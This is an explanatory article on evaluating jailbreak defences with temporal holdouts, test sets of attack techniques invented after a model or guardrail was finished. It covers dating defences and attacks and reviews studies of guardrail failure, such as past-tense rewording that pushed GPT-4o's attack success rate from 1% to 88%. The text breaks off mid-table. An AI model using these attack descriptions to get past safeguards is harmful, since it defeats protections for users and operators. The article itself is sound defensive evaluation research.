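# Temporal Holdouts of Jailbreaks: Testing Models on Attacks Invented After Their Training

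## What a temporal holdout of jailbreaks is

A temporal holdout of jailbreaks is a test set that contains only attack techniques that first appeared after a language model, or the filter that guards it, was finished. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safety training would have it refuse. Most jailbreak tests use techniques that were public before the test began. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its attacks from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions, and develops no new ones. A model's developers may have trained it on those same techniques or close relatives of them, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the model will resist new attacks. A temporal holdout addresses this by using only later techniques, which the developers could not have trained on.

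### Jailbreaks, and the defences against them

Language models learn from text, some of which would help a person do harm, so developers train them to decline certain requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kinds of answers they rated well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct or collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Both methods are forms of safety training.

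Adversarial training has a built-in delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, points out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. It describes the result as a "cat and mouse" game in which attackers find a new way in, developers update the model, and attackers look again. This delay is the reason to test by date. If safety training taught a model to refuse harmful requests in any form, the age of an attack would make no difference.

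Many companies add a guardrail around the model, a separate classifier that screens the user's message before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or both. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes training as the first layer, classifiers and guardrails as the next, and monitoring after release as the last, so that one layer may stop what an earlier one missed. A separate classifier is also easier to keep up to date, because a team can retrain a small detector every week. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and its safety training can run months behind the newest jailbreaks. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for its own detector, which was tested on a dated collection of 2023 jailbreaks. "Defence" will mean whatever is under test, whether a safety-trained model, a guardrail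 or the two together.

A technique is a reusable way of jailbreaking, and a prompt is one application of it. In role-play, for example, the user asks the model to answer as a fictional character to whom the ordinary rules supposedly do not apply. Changing the character, plot or harmful request makes a new prompt but not a new technique. Piet and colleagues split a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, the reusable wording, and a payload, the harmful request. One part of their collection contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts but only 76 distinct exploits. A detector that catches all 3,000 has passed at most 76 separate tests, and fewer if some of the exploits are rewordings of one another.

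An attack family is a group of techniques that work by the same mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts techniques into seven families, among them impersonation and fiction, persuasion, and encoding (writing the request in a disguised form). Maple and colleagues use four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. The two schemes classify techniques differently, which matters because whether a new variation on role-play counts as a new technique depends partly on how fine the tester's categories are.

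### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. A guardrail's false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it lets through.

Suppose a tester has 200 jailbreak prompts, and 50 of them get a harmful answer from the model alone, an attack success rate of 25%. The tester then adds a guardrail, which misses 20 of the 200 prompts, a false negative rate of 10%. The model answers 8 of those 20, so the attack success rate against the whole defence is 8 out of 200, or 4%. Multiplying 25% by 10% would have predicted only five successes. The multiplication works only if the two layers fail independently. A prompt strange enough to get past the guardrail may well get past the model too, so the tester has to run the layers together to measure the combined rate.

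Testers report a guardrail's false negative rate together with its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks, because neither rate means much alone. For example, a guardrail that blocks every message has a false negative rate of zero but is useless. Piet and colleagues hold the false positive rate at 1% or 0.1% before they compare detectors.

The attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. Some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at the request, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates. They score each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much usable help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts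 as a violation. They also send every harmful request without a jailbreak, because an attack looks more effective than it is if the model would have answered the plain request anyway. Across their eight models, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one.

### Four ways to divide the attacks

Anyone who tests a defence against jailbreaks must decide which techniques to use in its training and which to keep for the test. For example, there might be twelve techniques, one for each month of a year, in four families: role-play, encoding, persuasion and overload. Overload techniques give the model so much material that its safety training stops working.

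| Technique | First appeared | Family | Random split | Encoding left out | Dividing date 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | role-play | train | train | train |
| 2 | February | role-play | **test** | train | train |
| 3 | March | encoding | train | **test** | train |
| 4 | April | persuasion | train | train | train |
| 5 | May | role-play | train | train | train |
| 6 | June | encoding | **test** | **test** | train |
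| 7 | July | persuasion | train | train | train |
| 8 | August | persuasion | **test** | train | train |
| 9 | September | role-play | train | train | **test** |
| 10 | October | encoding | train | **test** | **test** |
| 11 | November | overload | **test** | train | **test** |
| 12 | December | overload | train | train | **test** |

A random draw of four picks techniques 2, 6, 8 and 11, and each of them has a relative in the training set. Technique 11 is the worst case because the defence has already trained on technique 12, which works the same way and appeared a month later. No defence in service in November could have trained on technique 12. A random split measures how well a defence recognises more of what it has trained on, which is a useful check that the training worked.

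The tester can split the attacks **by leaving out a family**, which here means withholding techniques 3, 6 and 10, training on the other nine, and then repeating this with each of the other families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for attacks that get a model to reveal its operator's hidden instructions. The detector was trained on three families of attack and tested on the fourth, and on average it caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. That is an impressive score on a much harder test than a random split. But all four families existed when the researchers ran the test, so the score doesn't measure how the detector would do against a fifth family invented later. The invented example has the same limitation, because the defence tested on March's encoding technique has already trained on attacks from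 December.

Both of these are retrospective splits, meaning that they divide known attacks without regard to when they appeared.

To split an archive of jailbreaks by date, the tester picks a cutoff, the last date on which anything could have entered the defence's training or configuration. With a cutoff of 31 August, techniques 1 to 8 go into training and 9 to 12 form the test set. Techniques 9 and 10 are new members of old families, while 11 and 12 belong to a family that did not exist in August. Attackers, rather than the tester, determined this mixture, and a tester who shuffles techniques or holds out a family cannot count on getting it.

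The tester works in December and already has all twelve techniques, so this is a backtest, which uses an archive and a defence trained as if the date were still 31 August. Piet and colleagues ran a test like this, training a detector on the first month of their 2023 archive and running it on the following nine. The weakness of a backtest is that later knowledge can influence the defence. The people who rebuild the August defence know what came next, and the language model they build it from may have descriptions of techniques 9 to 12 in its training text.

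In a prospective test, the team freezes the defence on 31 August and collects attacks from then on. The last four rows of the table are empty on that day. By the end of the year, the test set contains the same four techniques as in the backtest, and nobody has had to pretend not to know them. The drawback is that the team has to wait four months. A team that thinks of the idea only in December is worse off, because all twelve techniques go into the training set and the test set stays empty until a thirteenth appears.

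*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) contains a small real example of a temporal holdout. Its defence recovers disguised content from the inputs of models that accept both images and text, then runs that content through a guardrail again. The researchers implemented the defence on 31 May 2026, and four of their eleven attacks were created after they had fixed its prompts. However, all four late attacks use images, while five of the seven earlier ones use text, so a difference between old and new attacks might be a difference between text and images. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on image attacks alone, and the effect they had reported held for eight of ten pairings of guardrail and model. Four attacks is a very small sample, but the case shows that newer attacks can differ from older ones in more than their date.

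Backtests and prospective tests are both temporal holdouts, but not every test on recent attacks is one. In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed "emerging failure tests" for guardrails, which would be built from newly discovered failures, with some kept private by independent third parties. These tests have the same aim as a temporal holdout, and the researchers left building them to future work. But without a dividing date for each guardrail, a tester cannot tell whether an "emerging" attack is new to the guardrail or only new to the literature.

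Other fields whose inputs change over time split their data by date before anyone did so for jailbreaks. In malware detection, *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that a classifier's scores rise when it trains on samples newer than those in its test set. In drug discovery, teams test predictive models on compounds made after the training data ended. The word "backtest" comes from finance, where traders run a strategy over old prices. Jailbreaks are most like malware, because jailbreakers and malware writers often start from whatever the current defence stops, whereas chemists don't choose compounds to defeat a model.

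### What the test estimates

A temporal holdout estimates the chance that a technique invented in a given period after the dividing date succeeds against the defence. Write $D$ for the defence and $t_0$ for its dividing date. For a technique $T$, let $p_D(T)$ be the probability that an attack using $T$ obtains the harmful answer. For a period from $t_1$ to $t_2$, both later than $t_0$, the quantity is

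$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_D(T) \mid T \text{ first appeared between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2\,].$$

The tester estimates it by measuring the attack success rate of each technique in the test set and averaging over techniques. If techniques 9, 10, 11 and 12 succeed in 5%, 10%, 60% and 45% of attempts, the average is 30%. Pooling all the prompts can give a different result. If the tester had 700 prompts for technique 9, because role-play prompts are easy to find, and 100 for each of the others, the pooled rate would be 150 successes in 1,000 prompts, or 15%. That figure mostly reflects which technique has the most prompts. A tester who wants a yes-or-no verdict per technique can set a threshold instead. If a technique counts as successful when it works in at least 20% of attempts, two of the four succeed.

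An average success rate over techniques still depends on which techniques are included. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that attacks on one guardrail succeeded 3% of the time when generated by a genetic search and about 19% when generated by a language model. Against another safeguard, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, the rates were 75% for the genetic search and 7% for the language model. The genetic search had a far larger budget (a median of 720 candidates per harmful behaviour, against 24), so the figures do not show which way of attacking is better. They do show that a success rate depends on the population of attacks as well as the defence. In a temporal holdout, that population is whatever became public, or reached the tester, in the chosen months, so it excludes techniques that their inventors keep to themselves.

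The result also depends on how the jailbreaks are weighted. Piet and colleagues sample some of their jailbreaks by popularity on the website that listed them, so their figures come closer to the chance that a jailbreak in circulation on a given day succeeds. An operator worried mostly about ordinary misuse may prefer that, but one worried about a single capable attacker with a new idea needs the average over techniques, or even the maximum, which is 60% in the example, for technique 11.

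The result also depends on the period tested. The 30% in the example applies to techniques from September to December against a defence that stopped changing in August. It does not predict results for the following spring, when attackers will have had longer to study the defence, and it does not apply to the system after the developers retrain it on techniques 9 to 12.

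## Deciding whether known attacks can stand in for future ones

A retrospective split is much easier to run than a temporal holdout, because nobody has to rebuild an old defence or wait for new attacks. Testers therefore have reason to ask, before setting dates, whether a retrospective split would give the same answer about a defence's forward generalization. Forward generalization is how well the defence holds against techniques that did not exist when its developers made it.

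### Why a retrospective split may flatter a defence

The people who design a defence have usually read about the attacks they hold out, so those attacks can influence the design without entering the training data. A researcher who knows that attackers disguise requests as code will choose a training method or a threshold with that in mind. The researcher will also keep whichever design does better on the held-out family. After a few rounds, the held-out family has helped to shape the defence in a way that attacks not yet invented cannot.

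As with a backtest, a retrospective split can leak if the language model underneath the defence was trained on the held-out attacks, even when the team divides its own data carefully. The team usually can't check this, since model developers rarely publish everything they trained on.

Finally, attack families overlap. Withholding every encoding attack from training does not remove role-play prompts in which a character speaks in code. Different research groups may also give different names to techniques that work in nearly the same way, so training on one and holding out the other tests very little.

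### The case for leaving out a family

The opposing argument is that attackers seldom invent anything from nothing. Suppose almost every new technique combines old ones, such as a familiar role-play with a familiar encoding. For a defence trained on all the known families before release, only the combination will be new. Leaving a whole family out of training is a harder test, and testers can run it today. A defence that copes with a family it has never trained on should also cope with new mixtures of families it has trained on.

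The argument can be put in terms of $\theta$, the average success rate of future techniques. Let $q$ be the share of future techniques whose mechanism is new, let $a$ be the average success rate of new techniques from old families, and let $b$ be the average for techniques from new families. Then

$$\theta = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

A random split estimates $a$, and leaving out a family estimates $b$. If these estimates are 5% and 30%, then $\theta$ is 7.5% when a tenth of future techniques have new mechanisms, and 17.5% when half do. On these assumptions, 30% is a cautious estimate of $\theta$ in both cases.

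People who make this argument claim that $q$ is small. The 2023 archive that Piet and colleagues collected offers some support, since its prompts reuse a small set of exploits and the attacks changed slowly over the year. But ordinary users' reuse of old exploits doesn't show how often inventors come up with a new mechanism. The argument also depends on old attacks giving reliable estimates of $a$ and $b$, which the three problems above put in doubt.

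The best experimental result on this side comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its defence leaves a language model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words the model uses as it processes each new one. Training determines which heads to adjust and when to strengthen or weaken each. The researchers applied the defence to five open models, using only 30 training examples per model, half of them harmful. They then tested each model on 2,115 harmful prompts, 235 for each of nine attack types.

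In the main experiment, the harmful training examples were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and requests with an added string that an automated search had found to make models comply. The defended models rejected 96.58% of the test prompts on average. Six of the nine attack types were absent from training, but the test is less demanding than that sounds because five of the six are also automated searches for strings, and one of the five directly extends the search used in training. Only the sixth, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, has a different mechanism.

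Obidov and colleagues dealt with this by training again on plain harmful requests alone, with no jailbreaks. The models still rejected 96.44%, and they answered slightly more of the harmless prompts than before (98.52% against 97.68%). Training on hand-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.32%. If a defence can learn to recognise harmful requests from undisguised examples, it matters much less which families the tester leaves out, and perhaps which ones attackers invent next.

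That last step is weaker than it looks. With no added defence, the five models rejected about 71% of the same prompts on average, so a good part of the 96% comes from the original developers' work. Those developers may well have trained against some of these attacks, since researchers published the automated methods between 2019 and 2023, and two of the five models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, came out in 2024 and 2025.

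The choice of attacks also matters, because a string added to a harmful request leaves the request readable, and a defence trained on plain requests can detect it. The version trained on plain requests scored lowest against attacks that reword the request or bury it in other text, with 84.68% against the rewriting attack on DeepSeek's 7B model and 85.11% against hand-written jailbreaks on OpenChat 3.5. None of the nine types relies on encoding or translation, which hide the request. Rejection also fell, to 85.23% on average, when attackers tuned their prompts on the defended model, but that is a separate problem from whether an attack is new. The experiment shows that a defence trained on plain requests can work against known disguises, most of which leave the request readable, but not whether it would work against disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

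### Simulating the attacker

One response to the objection that a retrospective split uses a fixed set of attacks is to let the attacks evolve. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs an attacking program with a guardrail that keeps retraining on the results of the attacks. The attacker's pool of strategies grows from 50 to 200 as it collects published strategies and alters and combines those it has. The guardrail starts from Qwen3Guard, an open guardrail from Alibaba. The researchers saved both sides at seven stages and named each version after the size of the pool, so Guard-50 is the guardrail from when the attacker had 50 strategies.

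The researchers kept one set of attack families out of everything, including the attacker's pool and the guardrail's training, and separated families by mechanism rather than wording. They applied 30 strategies from these held-out families to 100 harmful requests, discarded near-duplicates of anything the system had used, and then froze the set of prompts. Guard-50 let through 54% of the prompts and Guard-200 let through 26%. The share let through was 38% when the attacker's pool grew without feedback from the current guardrail, and 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies.

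Training on a wider range of attacks helped against families that were missing from training, as the recombination argument predicts, but the miss rate on those families was still 26%. The final guardrail missed only 5% on average across nine public collections of harmful prompts, so results on a public benchmark may not predict how well a guardrail handles new attacks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of those collections contain many undisguised requests, which are easier to catch.

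Qi and colleagues note that "unseen" here means excluded from their own training pipeline. Qwen3Guard's developers may already have trained it on the excluded attack families, and the researchers who chose which families to exclude knew all of them.

They also ran every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, for 49 pairings in all. When the attacker comes from a later stage than the guardrail, the pairing works like a small temporal holdout. For example, Attack-150 got past Guard-50 on 84% of the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, with up to 60 tries per request. When the guardrail comes from the later stage, the pairing tests whether retraining has weakened its resistance to old attacks. There was no sign of this, as later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better.

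This is a cleverer test than a fixed split, but the simulated future still differs from a real one. The attacker's own inventions come from 15 kinds of alteration that the researchers listed in advance, carried out by a small open language model. A real attacker can have an idea that isn't on the list. When the researchers stopped the program from collecting new published strategies, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%. When they instead stopped it from altering and combining strategies, the rate fell to 56.5%. In this simulation, outside ideas contributed about as much as recombination, which counts against the view that new attacks are almost entirely recombinations of old ones.

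The program also admits a strategy to its pool only if it works at least 80% of the time on one small open model. This excludes any technique that needs a more capable target, perhaps because a small model can't follow the disguise. The targets also stay the same, whereas companies add image inputs, tools and longer memories to their models. Each of these gives attackers something new to exploit, as images did for the late attacks in *Blind, Not Weak*.

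The simulation also doesn't model how many weeks or months the growth from 50 strategies to 150 would take, so an operator can't use the 84% figure to estimate how long Guard-50 would have stayed effective.

### When newness hurt

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard, the model that Qi and colleagues later built on, was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%. Its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%, ranking fifth among the nine guardrails for which Young lists both figures.

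These are accuracies, so they count harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and the two sets contain very different mixtures. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will therefore do much better on the public set. (The sources in Young's dataset table add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total, but the published accuracies fit a count of 500.)

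Young's totals let us examine the harmful prompts separately. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and about a third of the new ones, so its large drop in accuracy reflects worse detection. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the change in the mix of harmful and benign prompts.

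A small drop isn't necessarily a good sign either. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, which Young presents as the best generalization of the group, but it started at 56.2% and classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly.

The 145 prompts were new mainly in their wording. More than half present the request as business or research, and a professional pretext is an old technique, closely related to impersonation. The harms were also partly new, because some of the prompts are close to the limit of what a policy would forbid. One example Young prints is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). A guardrail might reasonably allow that question, although Young reports close agreement between annotators on the labels.

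The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points, far too small to explain a 57-point fall. A more serious problem is that Young wrote the new prompts and, as the paper acknowledges, may have favoured styles likely to succeed, so they may be harder than the old ones. Young suspects that some guardrails had trained on the public prompts, many of which date from 2022 and 2023, but accepts that the experiment can't prove it.

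An earlier study has a much cleaner comparison because it kept the harmful requests the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 requests from a public benchmark and had a language model reword each as a question about the past. They ran the study in 2024, so the figures describe the models of that time. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests. When they tried 20 rewordings of each request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 88% of the requests.

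Some of that rise comes from having 20 tries, but a single rewording already succeeded 57% of the time. The 88% is based on GPT-4's scoring of the answers, and two other judges gave 65% and 73%. Success rates on other models ranged from 27% for Llama 3 8B to 98% for R2D2, an open model trained specifically against automated string searches.

The harms here were old, and only the wording was clearly new. The technique was hardly new, since it belongs to a known family in which safety training fails to carry over to an unfamiliar form of the same request. An attack published a few months earlier had sometimes even used the past tense as its final step. According to the recombination argument, a minor variation like this should have been the easy case.

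A retrospective split could have missed the past-tense attack. Translation into another language belongs to the same family, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. A tester who had held out translation, trained on the rest of the family and seen a good score would have expected the defence to handle the next technique too. In the formula, this problem affects $a$, the success rate of new techniques from old families, which can be high even when $q$ is small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess, without testing it directly, that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but represent tenses differently.

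They also compared the new technique with a known one, using strings that an automated search had found on a different model. By the same judge in each case, the results were:

| Model | Known attack (searched strings) | New attack (past tense, 20 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 65% |

A tester who had only the known attack would have concluded that GPT-4o was by far the safer model, but it was the weaker of the two against the new attack.

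Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When the rewordings made up 2% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. The model also refused more harmless requests about similar topics. That refusal rate rose from 3% to 6% when the rewordings made up 2% of the data, and to 22% when they made up 5%. They did not repeat the fine-tuning on GPT-4o.

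The repaired model refused past-tense versions of requests it had not trained on, so it had learned to handle the technique rather than memorise the prompts. This generalisation helps with patching, but it also makes old attacks a poor guide to new ones. Once developers have fixed the blind spot that past-tense questions exposed, the model's success on those questions is little evidence of how it will handle a new technique, even if the questions come from a held-out set.

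### A rule for choosing

A retrospective split is enough for decisions about how to design a defence. If a team is choosing between two training methods on the same base model, any leak from that model affects both candidates, so the comparison is still useful even if both scores are too high. The comparison of 26%, 38% and 49% in *DARWIN* is one example. A split is also enough to rule out a design that fails badly whenever an attack family is missing from its training, because there is little reason to expect it to do better against mechanisms nobody has seen.

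For these purposes, the tester should hold out whole families of attacks rather than a random sample, and should also train the defence once on only plain harmful requests, as Obidov and colleagues did. That extra run takes little compute and shows how much the defence depends on having seen the disguises before.

A retrospective split is not enough when someone will rely on the score itself after the defence is finished, such as when deciding to release a model, making a promise to a customer or making a claim to a regulator. It is also not enough for comparing products from different developers, because one may have trained on the held-out attacks and another may not, and the ranking can change on fresh prompts, as it did in Young's study. A bad score is still worth acting on, but a good one may only mean that the defence was exposed to the attacks during development.

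A team that can't wait for a temporal holdout can write a small private set of new prompts, as Young did, provided the set has the same proportion of harmless prompts as the old one and the team records what is new in each prompt. If the defence fails when only the wording is new, it has probably learned particular prompts. If it fails on a new kind of harm, the team should first check whether the defence's policy covers that harm, because more training on jailbreaks won't help if it doesn't. A temporal holdout measures failure on a new technique with a familiar harm. To call a technique new, the tester needs the dates of both the technique and the defence.

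## Setting the dividing date for the defence and for each attack

A deployed defence rarely has only one date. Suppose that in October 2025 a company runs an assistant built on another developer's model, with the company's own guardrail and system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation). The kinds of dates in this assistant's history are common.

| Date | What changed | What could have entered |
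|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Pretraining text ends | Published descriptions of attacks |
| 15 March 2025 | Safety-training data ends | Jailbreaks the developer collected or received in reports |
| 20 May 2025 | Developer releases the model | Last fixes before launch |
| 12 August 2025 | Developer updates the model without announcing it | Lessons from three months of use |
| 3 September 2025 | Company retrains its guardrail | Jailbreaks found in the company's own logs |
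| 9 October 2025 | Company edits the system prompt | A warning about a technique someone read about that week |

The dividing date is the latest of these, 9 October, because a technique published before then could have influenced at least one part of the system. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the last dates on which each part changed, then

$$t_0 = \max(t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

Suppose a technique first appears on 20 August. It is new to the model, which last changed on 12 August, but the company may have had examples of it when it retrained the guardrail in September. A tester who dates the whole assistant by the model's release in May will count the technique as new. If the guardrail blocks it, the tester will credit the assistant with generalizing to an attack that the guardrail may have been trained on.

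Testers can use an earlier dividing date if they test only part of the system. If they can call the model without the guardrail and the company's system prompt, its dividing date is 12 August, and the August technique belongs in the test. They can also ignore a change unrelated to safety, such as a new greeting in the system prompt, as long as they record the reason before they see any results. A model that can search the web is harder to date because it may find a description of the attack during the test. The simplest remedy is to turn search off.

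Setting the defence's dividing date requires a change log, which outsiders usually don't have. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) notes that the release date is a firm upper bound on the date of the training data for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the model file, but a less reliable one for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers. Some developers put a date in the name of each version, which helps, but that date doesn't show when they last changed the classifiers they run around the model. Without a log or a guarantee that nothing has changed, the only safe dividing date is the day of the test, which leaves no attacks to test with.

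### What a knowledge cutoff can tell the tester

The date developers publish most often is the knowledge cutoff, when the model's training text supposedly ends. Pęzik and colleagues built an external test of this date. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft questions from them, and checked the 8,415 candidates by hand. They kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event, such as the date of a celebrity's death. Each tested model answers every question or writes that it doesn't know. A second language model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

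With the scores in date order, an algorithm looks for places where the average drops. It chooses the breaks that minimize the squared distances of the scores from the mean of their segment, plus a penalty for each break. Suppose eight questions in order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their mean is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. A break in the middle gives halves with means of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances then add up to only 1.5. With a penalty of 2 per break, the total is 3.5, which is still lower than 6. A second break could reduce the squared distances by at most 1.5, which is less than its penalty, so the algorithm stops at one. The number of breaks doesn't have to be set in advance, so the algorithm can find several in the same model.

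Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, has two breaks. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. The second break is close to the January 2025 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to Anthropic. They suggest the first may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, after which Anthropic added newer material more selectively.

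Their results give a reason to doubt that explanation. Kimi K2, Mistral Medium 3, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B all have a first break on 26 February 2023, one week after Claude's. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a source of web text that all four companies used may have had less text from then on. Either way, a partial cutoff in one model is not good evidence about how its developer trained it.

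Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable than using the developer's declared date or a date measured from the model's scores. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year before both xAI's declared date and the break in its scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, but its scores fell in September 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024. A tester who used the measured date would treat an attack published in early 2024 as new to this model, although its training text may well have included descriptions of the attack.

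The method is designed to find the earliest probable cutoff, after which a user should stop trusting the model about the news. A temporal holdout needs the latest date on which any data could have entered training. A model can know little about the events of a given month and still have trained on a few hundred jailbreaks collected then. News questions also reveal little about safety training. Pęzik and colleagues found the same likely cutoff, October 2023, for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, although Meta released the second months after the first. Whatever Meta changed between the two releases did not affect the measured cutoff. A measured cutoff can show that a developer's declared date is too early, but it can't show that a later attack is new to the model.

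### Dating the attack

Attacks also have several dates. Suppose a researcher finds a new jailbreak on 10 January, tells the affected developers on 1 February, posts a preprint on 20 March and publishes the code on 15 April. An operator first sees the technique in its logs on 2 May, and by late June it is popular on forums.

If a defence has a dividing date of 1 June, the attack is new by its popularity date but old by every other date, and the developers have had the preprint for more than two months. If the dividing date is 1 April, the code release and the first recorded use also make the attack look new, although the preprint was already public. The best date for general use is that of the earliest public record that others can verify, here the preprint of 20 March. Popularity, by which Piet and colleagues sampled part of their archive, comes too late to show what a developer could have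 known.

The earliest trace is preferable because dating an attack too late is a worse error than dating it too early. If the tester dates an attack too early, the test loses an item it could have used and the result becomes less precise, but collecting more attacks makes up for this. If the tester dates an attack too late, the test includes something the defence may have trained on, and the result is likely to look better than it should. Collecting more attacks doesn't correct this if the tester dates them all in the same way.

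A paper's publication date can be years later than the attack it describes. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives 2023 as the date of a well-known attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, but its reference list cites the 2025 conference version. A tester who used the reference list's dates would treat the attack as new to any model finished in 2024.

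The trace should also show the technique itself, whatever its name. For example, the first public trace of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack is the attack from a few months earlier that sometimes ended in the past tense, even though nobody reading about it then would have called the past tense a technique. For each attack, the tester should keep a dated, archived copy of the trace, because forum users edit posts and authors revise preprints, so an attack in a preprint's third version may be missing from its first.

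Someone knows about a jailbreak before even its earliest public trace appears. A company that finds one in its own testing can train against it and never publish it, or warn other developers months before publishing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a security company, retrains its guardrail as new threats appear. Its staff collect techniques from client feedback, internal attack exercises, preprints and security forums. The first two sources are private, so the guardrail may be trained on a technique before any public trace of it exists.

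In the example, a defence with a dividing date of 1 March predates the preprint by almost three weeks, but its developers may have heard about the attack on 1 February. A tester can ask researchers whom they told and when, and can ask developers whether they knew. If the developers knew, the attack is not new to that defence. If nobody answers, the tester can leave a gap after the dividing date and use only attacks that became public, say, three months later. The gap should be longer than researchers usually wait between telling developers and publishing. It excludes some attacks and doesn't completely rule out private exposure, since a company may keep a discovery secret for much longer.

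Whether to exclude attacks that a defence's developers knew about before they became public depends on the purpose of the test. An operator that only wants to know how often newly public attacks succeed can include them, because the developers' early knowledge is part of the protection the operator gets. Someone who wants to measure forward generalization has to exclude them, because that knowledge may be the only reason the defence stopped them.

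### Deciding whether an attack is new

A late publication date isn't enough to show that an attack is new, because people often publish old techniques under new names. Three kinds of evidence help to decide, and each fails in a different way.

The quickest check is a mechanism label. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their dominant mechanism:

- searches guided by the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words;
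- shuffling or small edits to the text;
- prompts that another language model writes and refines;
- conversations that lead up to the request over several turns;
- weaknesses of particular models, such as poor safety training in some languages;
- persuasion and framing strategies designed by people;
- variations on complete templates.

The survey dates eight of its attacks to 2025, and all eight fall under types that already had an attack from 2023 or 2024. This is weak evidence that attackers seldom invent new mechanisms, because the researchers drew up the types after they had seen all eight. The labels also mix how the attacker produced the prompt with how the prompt works on the model. For example, a prompt labelled "written by another language model" may be ordinary role-play. Testers need labels that describe how the prompt works on the model, because that is what matters to a guardrail,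 and they need to fix the list of labels before they classify any late attacks.

The second kind of evidence is expert judgement. At Sangfor, staff decide whether a technique is new, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection "unreliable" for something so open-ended. People can recognise that two prompts with no words in common rely on the same trick. But an attack that has just broken a defence can look more original to them than one that failed. The tester should therefore have two people separately judge whether each attack is new, before anyone runs it, and write down the closest earlier technique they know of.

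The last kind is a distance to known attacks, which a computer can calculate. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ming and colleagues score the novelty of a text $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ closest examples in the guardrail's training set:

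$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x' \in \mathrm{NN}_k(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector for $x$, and $\mathrm{NN}_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the training examples. They use $k = 10$. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose there are four training examples, A to D, and two new prompts, P with the vector (1, 0) and Q with the vector (−0.6, 0.8). All six vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

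| Training example | Vector | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
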